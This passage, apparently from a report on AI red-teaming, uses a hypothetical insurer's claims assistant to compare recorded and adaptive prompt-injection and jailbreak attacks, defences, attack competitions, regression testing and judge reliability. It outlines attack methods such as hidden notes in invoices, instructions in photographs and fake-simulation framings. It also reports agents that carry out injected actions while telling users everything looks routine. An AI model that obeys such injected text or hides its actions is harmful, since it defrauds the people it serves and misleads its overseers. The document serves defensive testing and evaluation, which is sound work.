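He and colleagues also compared the most successful recorded attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of seven existing defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the recorded attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

These gaps are much smaller than those in the earlier experiments, and even they don't come from a like-for-like comparison. The recorded attacks ran on 420 test cases. Adaptive attacks take more resources to run, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases, choosing ones in which the undefended model had already been vulnerable. This selection probably raised the figures for adaptive attacks.

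The averages over all attacks, rather than the strongest ones, show more clearly where the gap comes from. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Recorded attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded no more often than the recorded ones, even though they were tested on more vulnerable cases, so on average they weren't stronger in themselves. They did succeed more often against the defences that had almost stopped the recorded attacks. The gap was widest for PIGuard, a filter trained on known injections. PIGuard scored best of the seven defences on recorded attacks and worst on adaptive ones, and the same was true on Llama-3.1-8B.

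Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found PIGuard the most resistant of the filters they tested. The two studies used different models and attacks, so neither ranking of defences is likely to hold for every model and attack. In both studies, PIGuard's near-zero score on recorded attacks did not predict how it would do against new ones.

He and colleagues then built their own defence, RETA. Before each action, the model must reason about whether it follows from the user's request. The training attacks come from a model that gets extra reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones. The average success rate across six kinds of adaptive attack was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest attack, a search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, reached 7.5% and 5%, respectively.

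Retraining Qwen3-4B with parts of the method removed gives a fairly direct test of how much training on recorded attacks helps. With no defence, the same search succeeded in 57.5% of cases. Training on recorded attacks alone reduced this only to 50%. Training on the varied new attacks reduced it to 17.5%, and the full method to 7.5%.

The 7.5% rate is three successes in 40 cases, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 20%. RETA also slows the agent and sometimes causes it to reject information it needs for the honest task. In some of the remaining failures, the model identified the injected instruction as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

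RETA's designers also ran the attacks on it. The designers of Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences in the earlier study, had also tested their own defence against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues later got past it in every case. RETA's results are promising, but a test by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

### How realistic are these attackers?

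Tarn could fairly object that its customers aren't AI researchers. In several experiments the attackers had information no policyholder would get. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and gave their reinforcement-learning attacker a description of each defence. A customer whose claim fails may get only a short rejection letter.

Security researchers make this assumption on purpose, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret can fail as soon as the design leaks. The results don't depend entirely on inside knowledge. Search beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about that defence, and the contestants didn't know which defences they faced. But the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, which is much more than Tarn's customers see.

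The number of attempts also differs. Nobody can send Tarn 800 versions of an invoice without someone noticing, and even the 13 queries that a typical search needed against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro would look odd on a single claim. This objection is strong if the attacker has to practise on Tarn's own system, but weaker if they can practise elsewhere. CAISI's results in the other three environments suggest that practising elsewhere can work.

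Nasr and colleagues also tested most defences one at a time, while a company would normally combine several, though some of their results do involve a combination. Their search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone and 64% of the time when PIGuard screened its inputs. But adding PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 73% to 38%, and an insurer is unlikely to keep a filter that reduces its assistant's work that much.

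Neither study included a human reviewer, a limit on payments, or a system that sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues explain that injections in most of their scenarios are bound to fail against such a system, because the text can't change which actions the agent takes, but that this design suits only some tasks. Tarn might use a simpler version and let the assistant send money only to bank accounts that a handler has already approved. A hidden instruction could still cause an overpayment, but it couldn't send the money to a stranger.

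The very high success rates therefore apply mainly to systems that rely on a model to recognise an attack, so they are a poor estimate of how often fraud would succeed against a whole claims department. They are better evidence that known-attack tests understate the risk, because those tests found low attack success rates for many defences that a determined attacker could break.

### The gap on models from 2026

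Most of the models in these experiments are old or small. The closest comparison for more recent models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested three Claude models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. The attacking programs could see only the models' text replies.

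The static attacks used six fixed ways to disguise a request, such as encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing the target's replies. In the tree search, the language model wrote several versions and used the target's replies to choose the most promising ones to develop further. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

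| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, share of requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, share of requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The first row can't be compared directly with the others because it counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt. The disguises produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5, so they worked on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. Tree search worked on at least eight times as many requests as the disguises did on Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5.

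The gap between the success rates of new and known attacks is now about five to eight percentage points, compared with 70 in CAISI's experiment, but the ratio between the two rates is at least as large. The ratio matters more to a company that has estimated its losses from its score against known attacks, because the estimate could be too low by a factor of eight or more.

A determined attacker could probably exceed these figures. Freely available language models generated the attacks without a human expert, and the successful ones usually needed only one or two rounds of revision. The study measured jailbreaks, so the ratios may differ for instructions hidden in documents.

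The persuasion rewrites are static attacks, but their wording is new each time. They did almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1 but hardly worked at all against Fable 5. A tester who can't run an adaptive search may still learn something by having a program reword the stored attacks, but a low success rate for the reworded attacks isn't reassuring on its own.

### What the developers report

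Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark consists of 1,804 recorded attacks from public red-teaming competitions, selected because they worked on several models. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

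These known-attack scores warrant caution because every attack was written for a model other than the one being scored. According to the card, models that the contestants had targeted usually score worse on the benchmark, because many of the attacks fit those models' weaknesses. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not in the competitions, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

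The results for Opus 5 suggest how quickly such a score can go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts when the model came out. The September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, put the rate at 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed some test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

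Figures for adaptive attacks also exist, but only for particular uses. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is very resistant. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of at least one success in 200.

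The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 worked in a web browser. By the formula used earlier for clean runs, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

A good result in one use doesn't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Fable 5.1 shows a much smaller difference on Gray Swan's recorded attacks, which succeeded 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts on graphical interfaces and 0.3% on coding. If Tarn's assistant clicks through an old claims program on a screen,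 a coding score from the model's developer is of little use.

The evidence on OpenAI's and Google's models is older or less direct. The side-by-side results from Nasr and colleagues are for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and the figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash covers only recorded attacks. None of these results is enough to estimate the gap for the two companies' current models. OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

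Tests with known attacks can show that a new version of a model is safer while tests with new attacks show the opposite. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of Gray Swan's recorded injections after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but in Franco's study the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion rose from 2.7% to 8.2%. The two tests measured different kinds of attack, and Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. Still, if Tarn had used only the recorded injections to decide whether to upgrade, it would have seen the improvement and missed the rise.

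## How do red teams look for failures nobody has recorded?

A red team usually works backwards from a harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend deciding what could go wrong in the real world, then working out how someone could cause it. They find this gives more useful results than starting from an attack technique. Tarn's team might start with the claims assistant recommending payment for a repair that never took place. Possible causes include a false invoice, a hidden instruction, a stolen login, and a handler who approves whatever the assistant suggests.

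A red team can narrow this list by considering what the system can do. Large models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which turns data into a string of ordinary characters, so they may follow instructions written that way. If Tarn's assistant runs on a small model that can't read base64, testing it with encoded instructions is probably a waste of time.

### Writing the brief

Next, the team writes down its threat model. For Tarn, the attacker might be a policyholder who can submit ten documents, sees only the letters Tarn sends back, and wants £2,000. The brief also covers what the testers may access, such as the live payment tool, and what help they get. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which deals with much stronger attackers, proposes giving red teams insider credentials and full knowledge of the system. Tarn could do this on a small scale by giving its testers a handler's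 login, which they might otherwise need a week to steal.

The wording of the instructions affects what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found 13 ways they differed, including the length of the instructions and whether they gave examples. One exercise simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while other instructions were hundreds of words long.

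They then turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each version to the same attacking model, and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Since there were only five original sets, something else about them may explain these differences.

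The evidence is better for the choice of harm, which the researchers varied deliberately. Naming a different harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching the target model (about 1.31). The attackers in this experiment were AI models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. Still, if Tarn's brief mentions only invoices and the testers find nothing in two weeks, Tarn has learned very little about failures involving photographs.

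### Trying an idea and varying it

Testers start by using the system as a customer would, noting what it reads, which tools it uses and how it responds to mistakes. They use these observations to guess where it is weak. When Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts images and text, the model usually refused typed harmful requests but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as words in an image.

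Tarn's testers might therefore suspect that the claims assistant treats words in a photograph as instructions. They can check this harmlessly by photographing a sign with an instruction to include a particular word in the summary. If the word appears, they vary the language, the position of the sign and the type of claim. An effect that occurs with only one photograph may be a quirk, but if any legible sign works, the engineers have a general fault to fix. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *CART* that, in automated tests, a failure that recurs across different settings and formats is more informative than the same template failing repeatedly.

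### Rating, recording and stopping

Zhang and colleagues score each failure on its severity (weighted 35%), how far the damage could spread (25%), how reliably the failure recurs (20%), and the judge's confidence (20%). They score the first three from 1 to 5 and rescale confidence to a maximum of 5.

If Tarn's testers discover the triple payment for one dent, they might rate it 3 for severity, 4 for spread and 5 for recurrence, with 90% confidence, which counts as 4.5. The score is 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.20 × 4.5 = 3.95, which falls in the second-highest of four priority levels. The highest starts at 4.2. The weights are a policy choice, and an insurer that fears a single ruinous loss would give severity more weight.

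Red teams should record a finding in enough detail for someone who wasn't there to repeat it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing platform that stores the exact prompt and reply, the attack method, the severity, and a link to the full conversation.

Many exercises stop when the time runs out. Feffer and colleagues found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Böhme offers a more principled rule, based on how many more tests the next discovery is likely to take. The expected number is 1 divided by the chance that the next test finds something new. In the earlier example with 400 successful attacks, the chance that the next attempt would reveal a new method was about 0.15%, so Tarn should expect to need about 670 more attempts to find one. If each attempt takes £5 of a tester's time, the next new method would cost about £3,300, provided the testers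 keep searching in the same way.

A team can also repair the system and attack it again. *ARES* (2026), which describes a program that finds and repairs weaknesses in language models, reports that the rate at which red teaming found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after one repair. Many of the remaining failures involved complicated reasoning or requests that were only arguably harmful, and the paper argues that removing them would typically make the model refuse too many legitimate requests. For Tarn, that would mean turning away honest claims. A drop of this size is a good reason to end that search, but it is weaker evidence that the system would withstand other attackers, since Nasr and colleagues broke many defences that attacks had almost never succeeded against in earlier tests.

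### How a program searches for new attacks

Like the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search repeats a cycle of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. In CART, which Zhang and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, one language model writes a test, the target responds, and another model judges the response. CART saves the judgment and uses it to decide what to test next. It first covers each of 12 kinds of risk, then tests more heavily those where it has found failures.

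To choose between kinds of risk, CART uses a method called Thompson sampling. If a kind of risk has produced f failures in n tests, the program draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which covers the plausible failure rates given those results. It then tests whichever kind of risk got the highest number. At Tarn, the records might look like this:

| Kind of attack | Tests | Failures | Average draw |
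|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in invoices | 20 | 6 | 32% |
| Emails from a fake manager | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Words in photographs | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The program would choose photographs about two times in three, because it has no evidence about them yet. The fake manager would beat the hidden instructions only about once in 230 draws. CART can therefore keep testing a known weakness while still trying untested attacks.

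CART requires each new test to differ in some recorded way, such as its language, format or supposed author, to avoid near-copies of one success. When Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents, CART still concentrated on variants of one weakness, in which an attacker registers a malicious tool for the agent to use.

The results also depend heavily on which models run the search. Zhang and colleagues tested one target, Kimi K2.6, with all 49 pairings of seven models as attacker and judge. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%, while replaying stored prompts gave rates of 0% to 5.5%. GPT-5.5 averaged 58% as the attacker, and the next best model averaged 26%. The choice of judge mattered less overall, but with GPT-5.5 attacking, the rate was 28% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Part of that gap may exist because the judge's verdicts also steer later tests.

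Like other red-team results, these figures don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. If Tarn's vendor reports that an automated red team succeeded only 8% of the time, Tarn should ask which model carried out the attacks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attack an agent that operates a web browser. The attacking model drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can revise the draft several times before choosing a final version.

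In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that didn't appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports, but the announcement gives no success rates. Tarn couldn't copy the whole method, because the attacker learns from reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to customers.

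### What people add

An automated search needs a goal, so somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Microsoft's testers have posed as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot responds. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for recognising a risky reply.

A tester at Tarn might play a man whose wife has died in a crash. Suppose the assistant thanks him for his claim and cheerfully asks for clearer photographs of the wreck. A judge that checks only for wrong payments and leaked secrets would pass this reply, but most people would see the problem at once.

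A specialist such as a former repair assessor may know that replacing a certain bumper means recalibrating the sensor behind it, and may check whether the damage estimator includes that work. Failures may also depend on language and culture. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Their safety training was only in English, but Microsoft found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume that this holds for languages with less training data, or that every culture defines harm in the same way.

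People are also good at combining weaknesses in different parts of a system. In the Microsoft operation that ended with the theft of private data, testers wrote the prompts by hand with the whole system in mind. Programs may be catching up, since OpenAI's attacker can lead an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Recognizing a harm that nobody has listed seems harder to automate.

### A competition with 464 attackers

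Gray Swan has used a public contest to search for new prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

In each scenario, an AI agent had a legitimate task, and the contestant could write one part of what the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. At Tarn, an equivalent attack would make an assistant approve a false invoice and tell the handler that everything looks routine.

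The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Newer models have since replaced both.

These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

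For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the contestants had been running out of working attacks, the growth would have slowed. But they may not have kept finding new kinds of failure, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario. A contestant who changed one word of a successful attack, or reused it in another scenario, could score again.

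If one of Tarn's testers finds a method that works once in twenty tries and then uses nothing else, successes will keep rising at a steady rate while the number of known methods stays at one. For several models in the contest, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants may have found effective strategies then and started reusing them.

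A count of distinct methods would show more clearly whether the search was running out of new ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses measures closer to this, including the number of unique, confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time and how much they differ from known attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues looked for attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. They found five groups, containing 117 attacks in total. One person wrote the largest group, whose 63 attacks all presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote a whole group, and nine people contributed to the fifth. Four of the 464 contestants therefore supplied 98 of the 117 attacks.

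The rest of the contest was uneven too, with the 50 busiest contestants responsible for about 88% of both attempts and successes. If Tarn picked five contestants at random as its red team, it would have about a 96% chance of including none of the four people behind those groups. Tarn would presumably choose more carefully, but it may not know in advance who has the right idea. A large contest is more likely to include such a person. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests as particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks.

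The contestants had advantages that Tarn's customers lack. They could read the whole conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could see which tools the agent had used. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks.

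That description is a little too strong. The averages include failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker might do better than 0.5%. Contestants also couldn't continue an attack over several turns, though doing so might have helped them. The judges scored each attack only once, and a successful attack did not always work again on the same model.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed recent exercises and found no clear agreement on what AI red teaming meant or what role it should play in regulation. The paper argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk came close to security theatre, which is protection that looks reassuring but does little to make anyone safer. It accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but then the public can't tell whether an exercise was serious.

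Attack success rates can be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the second had one. In another study, the supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

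Judging errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it mostly counts failed attacks as successes on one system and mostly misses successful attacks on the other, the measured rates could be 60% and 46%, and a buyer might choose the second system for its lower rate even though it is no more resistant to attack.

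Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to red teaming exercises that produce rates for comparison. They point out that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof", a demonstration that a failure is possible. This is probably the best reply to the charge that red teaming is theatre. Such demonstrations have led to repairs. After Microsoft's testers found the outdated video component, the service's engineers updated it and isolated it from the network. OpenAI retrained its browser agent on the attacks that its automated attacker had found and gave the new version to all users.

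When a company announces that its red team found nothing serious, outsiders need to know what the testers looked for and how hard they tried. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should adopt the habits of computer security, where the testers and the organisation under test agree on goals, rules and reporting in advance. They find that AI red teams often lack explicit ways of holding either side to account. Majumdar and colleagues worry instead that even a well-run red team is only a small part of what makes a system safe.

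Proposals for better reporting have become more specific since 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a red-team report should state the threat model, the parts of the system open to attack, and the design and limits of the tests. It also recommends that researchers report failures and null results as well as successes. Feffer and colleagues would add the testers' instructions, or at least a description of them where publishing the full text would help attackers.

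Practice has changed less. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists specifications for red teaming as work to be done, including rules for fixing and retesting what the team finds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on outside checks of its safeguards, partly because its framework mentioned external red teamers without describing their expertise or methods. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues found that some developers and researchers publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others say they did red teaming but don't describe the instructions.

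## How does a red-team finding become a regression test, and how long does it stay useful?

Suppose one of Tarn's red-teamers uploads a repair invoice containing a note to the claims assistant in small grey type. The assistant recommends payment, even though the claim lacks the photographs that Tarn's rules require. The engineers will fix this, but they also want to know if the fault ever returns, so they have to turn the tester's attack into a test that a program can run.

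### From one success to a stored test

The engineers first repeat the attack on the same version of the assistant, since it may have worked by luck. If it works 12 times in 20, luck is ruled out, and the true success rate is probably between 36% and 81%.

Testers also need to record the whole setup, including the model version, the instructions, the attached documents and the settings. Even the date can matter, because the software that passes messages to a model often adds today's date to the model's hidden instructions. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, reran 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. With an identical setup, all 786 produced the same replies as before. The researchers then changed only the date, trying eight others between 2024 and 2026. On each new date, 15% to 32% of the jailbreaks stopped working. About 54% failed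 on at least one date, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

If Tarn reran its invoice on only one day, it might therefore credit a fix with a change that the date caused. None of the eleven popular testing tools that Zahran and colleagues checked sets a fixed date by default. Using the same date makes two versions comparable, and adding a few other dates brings the test closer to the live system's conditions. The effect was smaller on a larger Llama model, where 10% to 16% of the jailbreaks stopped working. Nobody has measured it for the big hosted models that a company like Tarn would use.

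Next, the engineers cut the attack down to the parts it needs to work. The tester's claim file had twelve pages, a garage's letterhead and three earlier emails. The engineers remove one item at a time and run the attack 20 times after each removal. They leave out the emails if the success rate stays near 60% without them, but keep the letterhead if removing it drops the rate to 10%. The short version takes less compute to run and shows what a fix has to address. The original is still worth keeping, in case the engineers removed something that matters on a later model.

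The engineers then write variants that move the note to another page, translate it, or put it in an email. They should also write harmless cases, such as a genuine invoice with a note from the garage about a delayed part. Otherwise, an assistant that rejects every invoice with a note would pass.

The judge for this test can be a simple rule that checks whether the assistant recommended payment. The rule should check only the recommendation, not the covering message, because an assistant could write that photographs are missing and still recommend payment. Gray Swan's contest, described earlier, used a program to check the agent's action in 39 of its 41 scenarios.

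The number of runs needed depends on the lowest attack success rate Tarn wants to detect. If the attack came back at its old rate of 60%, five runs would miss it only 1% of the time. If it came back at 5%, five runs would miss it 77% of the time, and Tarn would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is roughly what the 3/n bound gives.

In a large suite, a pass threshold of zero successes can block releases that are no worse than the last one, even though it seems right for an attack that costs money. Suppose Tarn stores 300 attacks, runs each five times, and each still works once in a thousand tries. At least one attack will succeed in 78% of releases even if nothing has got worse. A more practical rule is to rerun an attack 59 times after one success, and to block the release if it succeeds again.

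The suite should run after any change to the assistant, and also on a schedule, to catch the unannounced vendor updates mentioned earlier.

Deciding when to retire a test is harder. If Tarn stops accepting invoices by email, it can drop the email variants. A long run of failed attacks is a weaker reason to drop a test. In Franco's study, persuasion hardly ever worked on Claude Fable 5 but worked much more often on Fable 5.1, so anyone who had dropped their persuasion tests after Fable 5 would have missed the rise. Tarn could run old tests monthly instead of deleting them.

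### What the stored test is good for

Suppose that six months later Tarn's customer service team asks for a friendlier assistant, and somebody adds an instruction to take customers' documents at face value, which makes the grey note work again. Nobody considered invoices when making the change, but the suite runs that night and the engineers see the failure before the new instruction reaches customers. At 2p a run, the 1,500 runs cost £30, so Tarn can afford them for every release. A two-week red-team exercise for each small change would be impractical.

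Tarn can also use the suite to compare versions, provided it runs the old and new ones under the same conditions. On the ordinary test questions that Zahran and colleagues used, changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about two percentage points. A few changed results between two runs are therefore weak evidence that an update made the assistant worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* adds that the comparisons leave a record of why a company accepted an update or rolled it back.

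### Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks

The best evidence on how stored attacks behave comes from Gray Swan's contest. Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once against the contest's 13 models and two others, but skipped the computer-use attacks on models that can't read images.

Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had broken. At least 50% worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these failures are expected, because testers rerun only the attacks that succeeded, and some of those succeeded by luck. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks once each, of which 100 work 80% of the time and 900 work 1% of the time. On average they record 89 successes, 80 from the strong attacks and nine from the weak ones. If they rerun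 those 89, only about 64 will work, even though the model hasn't changed. The jailbreaks that stopped working on a different date probably include many similar borderline cases.

How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it originally broke. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

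Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training. That is plausible, but contestants could also reuse a successful attack on other models. Some of the 44 attacks may have worked on weaker models first, which would make their transfer look more impressive than it was. The sample is also small and comes from a single contest.

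The rerun also shows how quickly a collection of attacks can become less effective. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had written some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, the others must have succeeded at least 36% of the time on the old model and at most 19% on the new one, so Gemini 3 Pro did resist these attacks better. The rerun didn't test whether it would resist attacks written against it.

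### Which attacks to keep

Tarn should store every attack that has broken its own assistant, however crude, because the suite is meant to detect those faults if they return. For the rest of the collection, the contest results suggest favoring attacks that broke the strongest models. If Tarn filled its suite with attacks that only worked on Qwen3 VL, an assistant built on Opus 4.5 would pass every test, and Tarn would learn almost nothing from the result.

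A company that builds a regression suite from public attacks may not get the strongest ones. Gray Swan published 95 of its attacks, all of which had broken Qwen3 VL but none of which worked on any closed commercial model. The organisers had good reason to withhold the others, since publishing them would have helped fraudsters. But a company that downloads the 95 gets the attacks least likely to work on a strong commercial model. To test against the full collection, it would have to ask Gray Swan to run it.

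The weak attacks become useful again if Tarn switches to a cheaper model. When the engineers store a new finding, they could run it on several models, including one stronger than their own, and record which ones it breaks. That costs a few pounds, and they can later use the record to see which tests are relevant to a proposed switch.

### How a suite becomes misleading

Developers can make a regression test pass by fixing only the attack they can see. If Tarn's engineers know that the note in the stored invoice is in the footer, they can instruct the assistant to ignore footers, and the test will pass. The assistant may still follow a note in the margin. Although nobody has cheated, the score now mainly measures whether the assistant ignores footers.

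Training can cause the same problem on a larger scale. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that test data may leak into the examples developers use to tune their models, and that a model can look safe on a benchmark only because developers have patched it against the old attacks in that benchmark. As described earlier, defences trained on recorded attacks often failed against new ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports average scores of 97.5% and at least 99% on widely used safety tests in two evaluation frameworks. When scores are this high, the differences between models are hardly larger than measurement noise.

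Attacks also become less effective without any leak, because newer models resist them better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within one family. However, large models can be more vulnerable than small ones once an attack gets past their safety training, because they carry out complicated prompts better.

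### When the judge is wrong

Even a suite of good attacks gives bad results if the judge can't recognise a successful one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance. One attack, which tries many random variations of a prompt, looked like the most successful but came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

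Those results come from an unusually hard set of replies. The researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals. A judge would score much better on a normal run, where most replies are refusals. But Tarn relies on its judge for the doubtful cases, and the study gives little reason to trust a judge on those.

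Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases in which nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Newer judges also differ a great deal. When *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used five current models to judge the same 6,840 replies, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% of them harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5%.

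The voting rule then has a large effect. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate was 10.4% if one judge's vote was enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Opus 4.8 looked slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 under the one-vote rule, but Fable 5.1 looked three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 when the vote had to be unanimous. Franco also read a sample of replies that all five judges had rated harmful and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a disclaimer or an educational framing before supplying the harmful content, so a judge that read only the opening lines would misjudge them.

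If Tarn changes its judge between two releases, it may mistake a difference between the judges for a change in the assistant. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that how well a judge resists manipulation depends heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, describes a similar problem with its own earlier versions, where choices of method could be mistaken for differences between systems.

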